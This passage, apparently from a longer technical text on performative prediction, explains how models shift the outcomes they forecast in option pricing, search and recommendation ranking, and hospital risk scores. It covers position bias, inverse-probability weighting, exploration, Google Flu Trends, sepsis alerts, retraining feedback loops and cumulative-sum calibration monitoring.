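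A refitted model matches today's prices by construction, so a good fit to those prices is no evidence that the model is sound. A more useful check is to keep today's table or tree and compare it with tomorrow's prices, adjusting for the move in the index. A trading firm can also track how much the fitted numbers change from day to day and how steeply implied volatility falls from low strikes to high ones. That slope grew from 1.5 points in 1986 to 6.5 in 1992, and a model refitted daily would have adjusted to the change without any visible error.

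The probabilities that Rubinstein's method extracts from option prices are much harder to check against actual crashes. Crashes are rare, and because option prices include a premium for bearing crash risk, the extracted probabilities should exceed the true frequency of crashes even when traders judge the risk correctly.

None of these checks would show how many funds follow the same selling rule. An exchange or regulator that collected this information could calculate in advance how much the funds would sell. Under the rule in the example, funds insuring $50 billion would have to sell roughly $13 billion of shares after a sudden 10% fall. If that is more than buyers can normally absorb in a day, the funds can't all sell at the prices their strategy depends on. They should then hold fewer shares from the start or buy actual put options.

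## Recommendation and search ranking

A video platform or search engine can change behavior on its own because it controls what each person sees, whereas the Black–Scholes formula moved option prices only because many traders used it. The platform's ranking model predicts how likely someone is to click each item, or how long they will watch, and the platform puts the items with the highest predictions where people are most likely to notice them. Those items then get more clicks, which the platform uses to train the next version of the model.

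### How a ranking can confirm itself

Suppose a platform has two new videos, A and B, and 5% of the people who notice either one will click it. The platform tries each on 100 people. By luck A gets five clicks and B gets four, so the model predicts click rates of 5% and 4%. The platform then puts A at the top of the page, where everyone notices it, and B lower down, where 80% do.

Over the next 10,000 visits, A gets 500 clicks and B gets 400, exactly as predicted. Retraining on these clicks returns the same predictions, so the model is performatively stable, and its calibration curve lies on the diagonal. But if B had received the extra click at the start, B would now be at the top with a click rate of 5%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected after they are deployed show no need to change them.

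If only 56% of people noticed the lower position, B would get 280 clicks, and retraining would cut its prediction from 4% to 2.8%. The gap between the predictions for two equal videos would more than double. On a crowded platform, B might then drop off the page, and the platform would get no more clicks to correct the error. Watch time has the same problem, because people are more likely to start a video in a prominent place. Under retraining, such errors can stabilize or keep growing, depending on how strongly viewers respond.

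Older items also have a history of clicks that new ones lack. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects predictions at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Past engagement predicts future engagement so well that a model can rely on it too heavily. The model then tends to underestimate engagement with new content and overestimate it for old content. Pinterest's engineers reduced this bias by randomly hiding parts of the engagement history during training, which made the model depend more on the content itself.

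### How much position changes clicks

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the effect of a result's position in Google Search without Google's help. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that, for each search, randomly left the page unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or combined a swap with hiding. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay to notice. A person who repeated a search got the same arrangement.

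From September 2023 to January 2024 the extension recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers dropped each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently at the start, and pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

The result that Google ranked first got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one position. Moving it down two positions reduced its share by 27 percentage points, to about 16%. The result that Google ranked second lost 39% of its clicks when it moved to third. On pages with a shopping box, a one-place demotion combined with the ads and boxes reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

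A model trained on a 43% click rate at the top position would therefore predict nearly twice the true rate after a result moved down one place. The clicks do partly reflect quality, since Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than other results did when the extension put them there. But in every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks on average. Those clicks alone would have given a search engine's operators little reason to change its ranking, whichever arrangement they had started with.

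The researchers used these figures to estimate Google's performative power, which measures how much a platform can change people's behavior by changing what its algorithm does:

PP = max over a of (1/n) Σ E|z₀(q) − z_a(q)|.

The sum runs over n searches q. For each search, z₀(q) is 1 if the person clicks Google's first-ranked result under Google's own arrangement and 0 otherwise, and z_a(q) is defined the same way under an alternative arrangement a. Nobody can observe one search under two arrangements, so the experiment compares average click rates between randomly assigned groups. The drop of 27 percentage points implies a performative power of at least 0.27. The true value could be higher, because increases in some people's clicks may cancel decreases in others' when averaged, and because Google could make bigger changes than swapping two results.

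The experiment grew out of an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its own shopping service. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of a rival site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks in the top two. If a demotion combined with ads and boxes removes 53% of those clicks, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

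The researchers contacted the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The experiment also measured responses to single searches. If a search engine ranked badly for months, people might learn to look further down the page, and the effect of position would shrink.

### Users who try to steer their recommendations

People also change what they click because they expect the platform to learn from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built, which chose songs at random for everyone. They recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657. They told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. After a warm-up session, they also told some participants that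 the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened.

Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used those buttons 11.7 times on average in the five-minute session, compared with 6.4 times for those who thought listening time mattered most. Promising personal recommendations added 3.6 likes or dislikes and 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song. People who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song, apparently because they wanted to give feedback on as many songs as possible.

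Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but that can't easily explain why people told only about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than people told nothing about the algorithm. The effect on real platforms is harder to judge, because platforms seldom tell users so plainly what counts. In a survey afterward, about 47% described steering their own feeds. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. The 47% is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results had a standard deviation of 19 points.

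If a platform starts to rank by likes instead of listening time and users find out, a model trained on older data will predict too few likes, even if nobody's taste has changed. This is model-caused drift, but it depends on what users believe about the model. In their experiment, Cen and colleagues used the same algorithm for everyone and changed only how they described it. They warn that a new algorithm could get more clicks because people dislike its suggestions and are trying to correct them.

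### Google Flu Trends

A model that relies on search data can lose calibration when the search engine changes, even if nobody responds to the model itself. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. As the review *Social media* describes, Google compared 50 million common searches with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and kept the 45 that matched best. With so many candidates and only 1,152 data points, some searches matched by chance. The developers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is played in flu season.

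Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. That September Google introduced a new version fitted partly to data from the pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared it with the original. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than double the CDC's figure and peaked three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google recalibrated the model for the next season and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

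A common explanation for the overestimates is that alarming news about flu led healthy people to search for it. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* similarly found that flu searches spiked as coverage of COVID-19 grew, without a matching spike in the CDC's reports of flu-like illness. News coverage may well have inflated the estimates in the winter of 2012–13, but one season's coverage can't explain two years of overestimates.

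Critics of Flu Trends instead blamed changes to Google's search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could lead people who did not have flu to search for it. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked Flu Trends' errors. The long run of overestimates also began two months after the first announcement, which fits this explanation. But the evidence is indirect, because Google never published the 45 searches and outsiders could not check how much the changes had affected them.

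For Flu Trends these changes were outside drift, because Google would have made them even if Flu Trends had not existed. Its developers could have corrected much of the error without settling its cause. When the estimate was too high one week, the next week's estimate was usually too high as well, so recent errors could help correct new estimates. A model that combined Flu Trends with the CDC's delayed reports and its own recent errors had an average error of 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends alone. A model that used only the delayed reports and the usual seasonal pattern had an average error of 0.31 percentage points.

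### Recording probabilities and reweighting clicks

A platform can separate quality from exposure by adding some randomness to its ranking and recording the probability of each display. Suppose videos A and B are still equally good, but the audience consists of keen viewers, who click 8% of the videos at the top of the page, and casual viewers, who click 2%. Each group makes 5,000 visits. The platform usually puts A at the top for keen viewers and B for casual ones.

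| Viewers | Video at the top | Probability | Displays | Clicks | Clicks ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | A | 0.9 | 4,500 | 360 | 400 |
| Keen | B | 0.1 | 500 | 40 | 400 |
| Casual | A | 0.1 | 500 | 10 | 100 |
| Casual | B | 0.9 | 4,500 | 90 | 100 |

In the raw data A has a click rate of 7.4% and B of 2.6%, although the only difference is who saw them. Dividing each click by the probability of the display gives 500 weighted clicks for each video, or 5% of the 10,000 visits. This is inverse-probability weighting. The general formula for estimating how a new ranking policy would perform is

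(1/n) Σ r × π/p,

where r is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, p is the recorded probability of the display, and π is the probability that the new policy would have made the same display.

The platform should record p at the moment of display. In *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025) explain that estimating p later is difficult, especially on pages with complex layouts. They proposed using language models to estimate the effect of position from past clicks, but had not yet tested the method on live traffic.

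Netflix records exact probabilities when it chooses which image should represent a film or series. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, describe how the company serves randomly chosen images to a small share of its traffic and uses the weighted results to compare models. They consider the exact probabilities the most important reason that these comparisons agree with live tests. One new model improved the weighted score by 5.7% on one of five page layouts and by less on three others, but lowered it slightly on the fifth. In a live test of at least four weeks, the model produced a 0.127% gain in Netflix's main measure of how well members discover titles. Two simpler versions also had higher weighted scores on some layouts but produced no clear gain in live use, so the weighted scores help to choose candidates but can't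 replace a live test.

*Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that weighting becomes unreliable when probabilities are small, because a few clicks can dominate the estimate. Suppose the platform shows B at the top with probability 0.001 on each of 10,000 visits, or about ten times. There is about a 60% chance that nobody clicks, which gives an estimate of zero. A single click counts as 1,000 and gives an estimate of 10%, double the true rate of 5%. If the probability is zero, the platform never shows B at the top and has no clicks there to reweight.

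### Random exploration and what it costs

Platforms therefore reserve some displays for items that the model would not have chosen. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, does this permanently. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system has a small fixed probability of picking a video at random from all the candidates and inserting it at a random place in the feed. Kuaishou stores the responses separately from ordinary data.

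Random data are scarce, and a model that fits them may do worse on the videos people normally see. Kuaishou trains one neural network on ordinary data and a second on the random data. The second network also takes the first's internal representation as an input, and it makes the final predictions. During training, a penalty pulls it toward the first network, but only on examples that the first predicts better. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a public set of music ratings, using AUC calculated for each user.

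| Training method | AUC on songs people chose | AUC on randomly chosen songs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| Second network, no penalty | 0.629 | 0.683 |
| Second network with selective penalty | 0.654 | 0.684 |

In a live test on 10% of Kuaishou's traffic, the method raised the number of daily users by 0.07% (95% confidence interval: 0.01% to 0.13%) and completed plays by 0.28%. Total watch time did not clearly change. These results concern ranking and engagement, so they don't show whether the predicted probabilities became better calibrated.

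A platform can check calibration directly by displaying items at random. If it showed videos A and B from the first example in random order, each would be at the top half the time and get a click rate of 4.5%. The prediction of 5% for A would be too high and the prediction of 4% for B too low, although both matched the ordinary data perfectly. The platform would need about 7,000 random displays of each video for the half-point gap between predicted and actual click rates to reach twice its standard error, so it would usually have to pool videos with similar predictions. Random displays don't correct for users who steer their feeds, since someone who likes a song only to get more punk will do so regardless of how the platform chose it.

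Exploration reduces clicks. If people click 5% of the videos the model picks but only 1% of random ones, giving 1% of displays to random videos loses 0.8% of all clicks. That loss is large compared with the gains at Netflix and Kuaishou, which explains why platforms keep the random share small.

Pinterest lowers the cost by choosing which new items are worth exploring. It estimates an item's engagement rate as

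(αN + e)/(N + n),

where α is a prediction from the content and other information about the item, e is the number of positive responses so far, n is the number of displays, and N sets how much weight the prediction gets. For videos A and B, with α = 4.5% and N = 900, the estimates after 100 displays would be 4.55% and 4.45% instead of 5% and 4%. One lucky click would matter much less. Pinterest stops exploring an item once it has enough positive responses, or once even an optimistic estimate of its engagement is too low.

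### Holdout groups and the price of isolation

The benefits of exploration may take months to appear, because new content needs time to reach its audience. To measure them, Pinterest keeps a group of users who see only content that existed when the experiment began. The comparison group also sees newer content, but Pinterest removes an equal amount of content at random to keep the two catalogs the same size. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that long-term gains in retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploration. Their broader changes since 2024 contributed to a 350% increase in displays of new content. Comparing the groups measures the value of new content, but not what people would click without the model, because a model still ranks what they see.

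Tests that split only the users may also understate the effect of exploration, because a video that exploration helps make popular in one group may spread to the other. Google's researchers therefore divided the catalog as well as the users, so that each group had its own videos. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a test with ten slices of the catalog, and *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) used the same approach in a three-month study on a large short-video platform.

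Dividing the catalog can itself reduce viewing. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in *The Price of Isolation*. They used the same ranking policy in every group, so any difference came from the design of the test. In a group with 10% of viewers, cutting the share of creators from 70% to 10% reduced viewing time for new and unfamiliar content by 12.3% and completed views by 19.0%. In a group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, that viewing time fell by 29.8%. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

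Dividing a catalog between groups lowers the value of recommendations because each viewer's best match comes from a smaller pool. In the model, if exceptionally good matches are rare but much better than the rest, keeping a share p of the catalog loses a fraction 1 − p^(1/α) of the best match's value, where α describes how quickly such matches become rarer as quality rises. With α = 10 and p = 10%, the loss is 21%, regardless of the full catalog's size. Pinterest decided against dividing its catalog, partly because of this loss, and accepts some spillover between groups, which its engineers consider minimal.

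Live tests can also favor the model already in use. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) explain that a new model in a small test group has to work with data shaped by the old model's choices. For instance, if the old model ranks video A first and the new model would rank B first, the new model still starts with data in which A gets more clicks. The test may then underestimate how well the new model would do if it handled all the traffic. Training each model only on clicks from its own group would reduce this bias, but the new model would then have far less data, so the platform would need a larger test group or a longer test.

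## Hospital risk scores that change treatment

On a video platform, a high prediction tends to come true because a better position brings more clicks. Most hospital risk scores, by contrast, are meant to help doctors prevent the illness they predict. A score that succeeds then looks miscalibrated, as in the earlier readmission example. A score can also appear accurate while harming patients, if it leads doctors to withhold treatment.

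### How treatment hides risk

Suppose a score gives each of 1,000 patients a 40% chance of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. The forecast is right under standard care, so 400 would go into shock. Doctors instead give all 1,000 early antibiotics and fluids, and only 150 go into shock. The calibration curve now shows a predicted risk of 40% and an observed rate of 15%. It would look the same if the true risk under standard care had been 15% and the early treatment had done nothing.

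Treatment can also make a score appear to rank patients poorly. Suppose another 1,000 patients have a correct forecast of 20% and get no extra treatment, so 200 go into shock. The group with the higher forecast now has the lower rate of shock. The AUC for the two groups together falls from 0.62 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from random ranking, although the score still ranks patients correctly by their risk under standard care.

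The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, estimates the chance of septic shock if the patient receives only standard care, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. Once doctors respond to an alert, nobody can observe what would have happened under standard care alone. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study by Adams and colleagues of TREWS in more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. However, clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

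A randomized trial in Thailand gives firmer evidence that alerts change treatment. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. Even if prompt antibiotics cut a patient's chance of dying by 10 percentage points, treating eight more of every hundred patients promptly would lower the death rate by less than one point. The deaths prevented by such an alert therefore couldn't account for a 25-point calibration error.

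Successful treatment may therefore explain poor calibration, but a hospital needs evidence that it does. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies in 2024 and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, which would turn a forecast of 40% into an observed rate of about 32%. But *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review from January 2026, warns that many deployment studies only compare outcomes before and after a system is introduced, and that many early warning systems have not reduced deaths. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) describes a model for predicting death after surgery whose AUC fell modestly in live use. Clinicians had acted on some of its forecasts, but the patients also differed from those in the training data, so either could have caused the fall.

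### What retraining does to the next model

If the hospital retrains the model on the records of the first 1,000 patients, the new model will forecast a 15% risk for similar patients. If doctors treat only patients whose forecast is above 20%, they will stop giving this group early antibiotics, and 400 of the next 1,000 will go into shock. Retraining on those records will bring the forecast back to 40%, and doctors will resume the antibiotics until the next retraining lowers the forecast again.

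Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this "naive updating" and show that forecasts can either swing between two values, as here, or settle on one. The table compares the 20% cutoff with a gradual response, in which doctors treat more intensively as the forecast p rises. The rate of shock under the gradual response is 0.40 − 0.625p.

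| Model version | Forecast (20% cutoff) | Patients in shock | Forecast (gradual response) | Patients in shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 40% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 40% | 15% | 31% |
| 3 | 40% | 15% | 31% | 21% |
| 4 | 15% | 40% | 21% | 27% |

With the gradual response, the forecasts approach 24.6%, where they match the outcomes. Retraining has then restored calibration, but about 246 of every 1,000 patients go into shock, compared with 150 under the first model, because lower forecasts lead doctors to treat less. The forecasts settle because a one-point rise in the forecast lowers the rate of shock by less than a point. If it lowered the rate by a point or more, the forecasts would keep swinging up and down.

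The same error can affect a model's estimate of a single risk factor. Liley and colleagues give the example of a score that links a drug to emergency admissions. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them need emergency care. A new model fitted to the original prescriptions and the later admissions then understates the drug's danger. Liley and colleagues also prove that a better fitting method can appear to perform worse once doctors act on the forecasts, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

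Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), estimated the size of the problem with data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two US health systems. They simulated the use of models that predict death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023) reports the results for three scenarios:

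- A mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged, so a specificity of 80% would fall to between 73% and 49%.
- A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when developers built it after a kidney injury model was already in use.
- When a hospital introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

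The second and third results mean that a hospital can make a model's predictions worse even if it never retrains the model on data the model has influenced. If a kidney alert leads to treatment that also saves lives, signs of kidney trouble will become a weaker predictor of death, whichever team built the mortality model. The size of the losses depends on how the simulation represents doctors' responses, so they indicate a range of possible damage rather than what a particular hospital should expect.

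### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Doctors reserve some treatments for patients with a good outlook because the treatments are scarce or have severe side effects. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth, and treats only the patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center no longer treats the patients who would have benefited.

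Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast tumors. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumors and 40 with fast tumors survived six months, and the model predicts those rates correctly. Radiotherapy makes no difference to slow tumors, but only 20 of the patients with fast tumors survive without it. The new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

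A rise in AUC can be a good sign. If the center had previously treated nobody and now treated only patients with a good forecast, a rise would mean that the treatment was helping them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that interpreting the AUC requires knowing the earlier treatment policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

Calibration is more informative in this example because 20% of patients with fast tumors survive, while the model forecast 40%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, either because doctors treat each group as before or because the change in treatment has no effect. The direction of the error distinguishes this case from the sepsis score, where fewer patients fell ill than the model predicted. This inference assumes that nothing else changed at the same time.

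The proof covers a model with a single yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Patients who get the same forecast from a real score can respond differently to treatment. If treatment cuts the risk from 40% to 20% for half of a group and raises it to 60% for the other half, the group's observed rate stays at 40%. The calibration curve shows no error even though the score has changed many patients' outcomes.

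Retraining can also turn a harmful forecast into a calibrated one. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. In the paper's example, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has no outcomes from transplant patients on ECMO that could correct the model, just as a lender has no repayment records for applicants it rejected.

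### Monitoring patients who received standard care

For a model like TREWS, doctors do observe the predicted outcome in patients who received only standard care. Feng and colleagues propose monitoring the calibration curve in this group. If 1,000 patients have a 40% forecast and doctors choose 800 of them at random for extra treatment, about 80 of the other 200 should fall ill, which is still 40% regardless of how well the treatment works.

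Comparing patients with the same forecast is important because doctors give extra treatment mostly to high-risk patients. Those who receive standard care therefore have a lower average risk than the hospital's patients as a whole, and the score's overall error rate among them changes whenever doctors' trust in the score changes. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, this caused a chart of the overall misclassification rate to give many false alarms.

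The method is valid under either of two conditions. The first is that treatment is unrelated to the outcome under standard care once the forecast is known:

Y(0) ⊥ A | f(x).

A hospital can check a model's calibration on patients who received standard care if, among patients with the same forecast, the decision to give extra treatment is independent of the outcome they would have under standard care. This condition holds if doctors decide by the forecast alone, but fails if they use other signs of illness. Suppose half the patients with a 40% forecast look sicker and have a 60% risk under standard care, while the others have a 20% risk. If doctors give extra treatment to all the patients who look sicker, only 20% of the standard-care group falls ill, and a correct forecast appears to be twice the actual risk. If the hospital records the signs that doctors use, it can restore the condition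 by plotting a separate calibration curve for each type of patient.

The second condition allows such a bias as long as it stays the same over time:

E[Y(0) | f(x) = q] − E[Y | f(x) = q, A = 0] = h(q).

The first term is the true risk under standard care at forecast q, and the second is the observed rate in the standard-care group. In the example, h(40%) is 20 points. If the true average risk later rises from 40% to 50% and the bias is unchanged, the observed rate rises from 20% to 30%. It is still 20 points too low, but it correctly shows the 10-point increase.

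Doctors can come to trust the score more without violating the second condition. For instance, they might always treat patients with a particular warning sign that the hospital doesn't record, and treat some of the others according to the score. The condition fails if they change how they use the unrecorded sign. Doctors may do this when they suspect that the score has become unreliable, and the bias then changes just when the hospital most needs it to be constant. Feng and colleagues simulated a change in selection that partly hid the model's decay. When the change and the decay began at the same time, the chance of detecting the decay fell by 30%.

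### The cumulative-sum chart

A hospital that checked the curve after every few patients would eventually see a large error by chance. Feng and colleagues therefore use a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small errors until their total is too large to attribute to chance. The procedure has five steps.

1. The hospital collects an initial set of standard-care patients, during which it assumes the model is stable. It fits a calibration curve to them, which need not follow the diagonal.
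2. For each later standard-care patient i, it uses the curve, refitted to all earlier patients, to calculate an expected risk p_i. It then records the error (y_i − p_i)z_i, where y_i is 1 if the patient fell ill and 0 otherwise. The vector z_i can contain a constant and the forecast, so the errors register both a general change in risk and a change concentrated at high forecasts.
3. It adds the errors from every possible starting point t′ up to the current patient t and keeps the largest total: C(t) = max over t′ of ‖Σ (y_i − p_i)z_i‖. The bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the components. The hospital doesn't have to know when the decay began, because it tries every starting point.
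4. It simulates many sets of outcomes for the same patients on the assumption that the curve has not changed, and calculates the same statistic for each. It sets the control limit so that the share of simulated charts that have crossed it so far equals the false-alarm rate allowed by that time. With a total allowance of 10%, spread evenly, this share is 5% halfway through.
5. If C(t) exceeds the limit, the hospital investigates, corrects the problem and starts a new chart.

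The errors in step 2 come from logistic regression. If the probability of illness is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ+δ)·z)), where θ describes the original curve and δ is a change in it, then (y − p)z is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to δ at δ = 0. Its average is zero while the curve is stable and moves away from zero after the curve changes.

Suppose the expected risk is 20% for each of 50 patients, and 18 fall ill instead of 10. The total error, using only the constant in z, is 8, or 2.8 standard deviations. That would be strong evidence in a single planned test, but it is weaker here because the hospital checks repeatedly and tries many starting points. The simulated limits account for both. They also adjust for changes in trust, because each simulation uses the forecasts for the patients who received standard care.

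### Results in simulations and during the pandemic

In simulations with a 10% false-alarm target, the chart detected larger changes in calibration faster. False alarms exceeded the target when the initial set was small. When calibration decayed most among high-risk patients, detection was slower if doctors trusted the score more, because they left few of those patients on standard care. If doctors treat 500 of 1,000 patients with a 40% forecast, the observed event rate among the rest has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If they treat 950, the standard error is 6.9 points, and even a 10-point rise in risk is hard to detect.

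An alternative chart that reweighted patients by their probability of treatment detected nothing in the high-trust simulation, even though Feng and colleagues gave it the true probabilities. When the decay instead affected both the lowest and highest forecasts, trust made little difference to their own method because many low-risk patients still received standard care.

Feng and colleagues also tested the chart on records of 2,434 surgery patients from the University of California, San Francisco. They used patients from January 2018 to May 2019 to train a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after anesthesia. They began monitoring in mid-December 2019, after an initial set of 200 patients. They counted patients as having extra treatment if they received at least two of certain anti-nausea drugs. With a false-alarm allowance of 20%, the chart raised an alarm in late 2020.

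The alarm alone isn't enough to determine the cause. COVID-19 had changed which patients had surgery and perhaps their general health, and the anesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The change in drug practice could also have altered which patients remained on standard care, so selection might explain part of the alarm. When the researchers instead retrained the model after every 10 patients and began monitoring in October 2020, they detected no decay, and the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. But this was a simulated deployment on past records, so it tests how the chart responds to a real disruption more than how well it works when doctors act on forecasts.

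### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

A model can avoid much of the ambiguity by giving a separate forecast for each treatment, such as a 40% risk of shock with standard care and 15% with early antibiotics. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. In the radiotherapy example, the model would forecast 60% survival for patients with slow tumors, with or without treatment, and for patients with fast tumors, 40% with treatment and 20% without. The center would then treat the patients with fast tumors, who have the worse outlook but benefit from treatment.

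These forecasts remain meaningful when doctors change how often they use a treatment. The hospital can check each one on patients who received that treatment, if one of Feng and colleagues' two conditions holds for them. Estimating the treatment effects is the difficult part. Data from randomized trials are best, because treatment is assigned at random. Developers who use ordinary records have to assume that they have measured every important reason why doctors treat one patient and not another.

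Adding treatment to the model's inputs doesn't solve this. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that treatment often raises the predicted risk in such models. Suppose doctors treat only the sickest patients, reducing their risk from 40% to 15%, while the other patients have a 10% risk without treatment. If the model has no other way to distinguish the two groups, it will associate treatment with a risk five percentage points higher, even though treatment lowered the sickest patients' risk by 25 points.

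### Recording treatments and correcting for them

A hospital can also keep its existing score and correct the records. Ansari and colleagues estimate how many cases the score prevented from the change in treatment and the effect of that treatment. Suppose a score flags 20% of patients, and the share who get a certain treatment rises from 10% to 30% after its introduction. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 25 points in both periods, the score prevented illness in

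0.25 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 5%

of all patients. If the score affects care only through its alerts, all the prevented cases were among the flagged fifth. Their risk without the score was therefore 5%/20%, or 25 points, higher than the observed 15%, which recovers the original 40%.

This method estimates how accurate the model is, whereas the cumulative-sum chart only detects whether its calibration has changed. In simulations where the treatment rate had risen by 16 percentage points, the observed share of alerts that proved correct was about 65% too low, while the corrected figure stayed close to the true share. The result depends heavily on the assumed treatment effect. If the true effect were 15 percentage points instead of 25, the flagged patients' risk would have been 30%, and the model's forecast of 40% would be too high. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether unmeasured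 differences between patients have distorted the estimated effect.

Either approach requires good records. Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking how and when predictions influence decisions. A hospital should store the forecast, whether a clinician saw it, and what treatment followed. Recording the reason for treatment is also useful, since a doctor may have ordered antibiotics before the alert appeared.

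The times of these entries also matter when testing a model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) discusses the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. Much of this apparent accuracy came from signs that doctors were already worried. The figure fell to 63% when the model was tested only on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

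### Holdout groups and the cost of withholding a score

Liley and colleagues suggest a simpler source of data unaffected by the score, a random holdout group of patients for whom the hospital doesn't calculate it. Doctors treat this group using their own judgment, so the patients' outcomes show the risk under usual care. The hospital can use those outcomes to check the current model or train the next one. The score can still affect the group if doctors have learned from it which symptoms to worry about and apply that knowledge to everyone.

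The ethical objection is that these patients lose any benefit of the score. Ansari and colleagues compare the arrangement to a perpetual or recurring randomized trial, and argue that withholding the score may put patients at risk once it has become part of standard care. In the first example, 384 patients with a 40% forecast would be enough to estimate their risk to within about 5 percentage points, but withholding the score from them would cause 96 additional cases of shock, which no hospital could justify to check calibration. If the score lowered the risk only from 40% to 38%, withholding it from the same group would cause about eight additional cases.

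The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the score helps, as seems to be true of many early warning systems. A hospital then has good reason to start with a randomized comparison, which would measure the benefit to patients as well as the model's accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend assigning whole units, hospitals or teams to use the score or not. They warn, however, that such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

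A hospital can choose the size of a holdout group by weighing the harm to its members against the harm that a poorly trained model would do to everyone else. Let N be the number of patients before the next update and n the number held out. Suppose each held-out patient has an extra risk k, and errors in the new model add a risk of c/n for each of the others, since more data make those errors smaller. The expected number of additional cases is

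kn + (c/n)(N − n),

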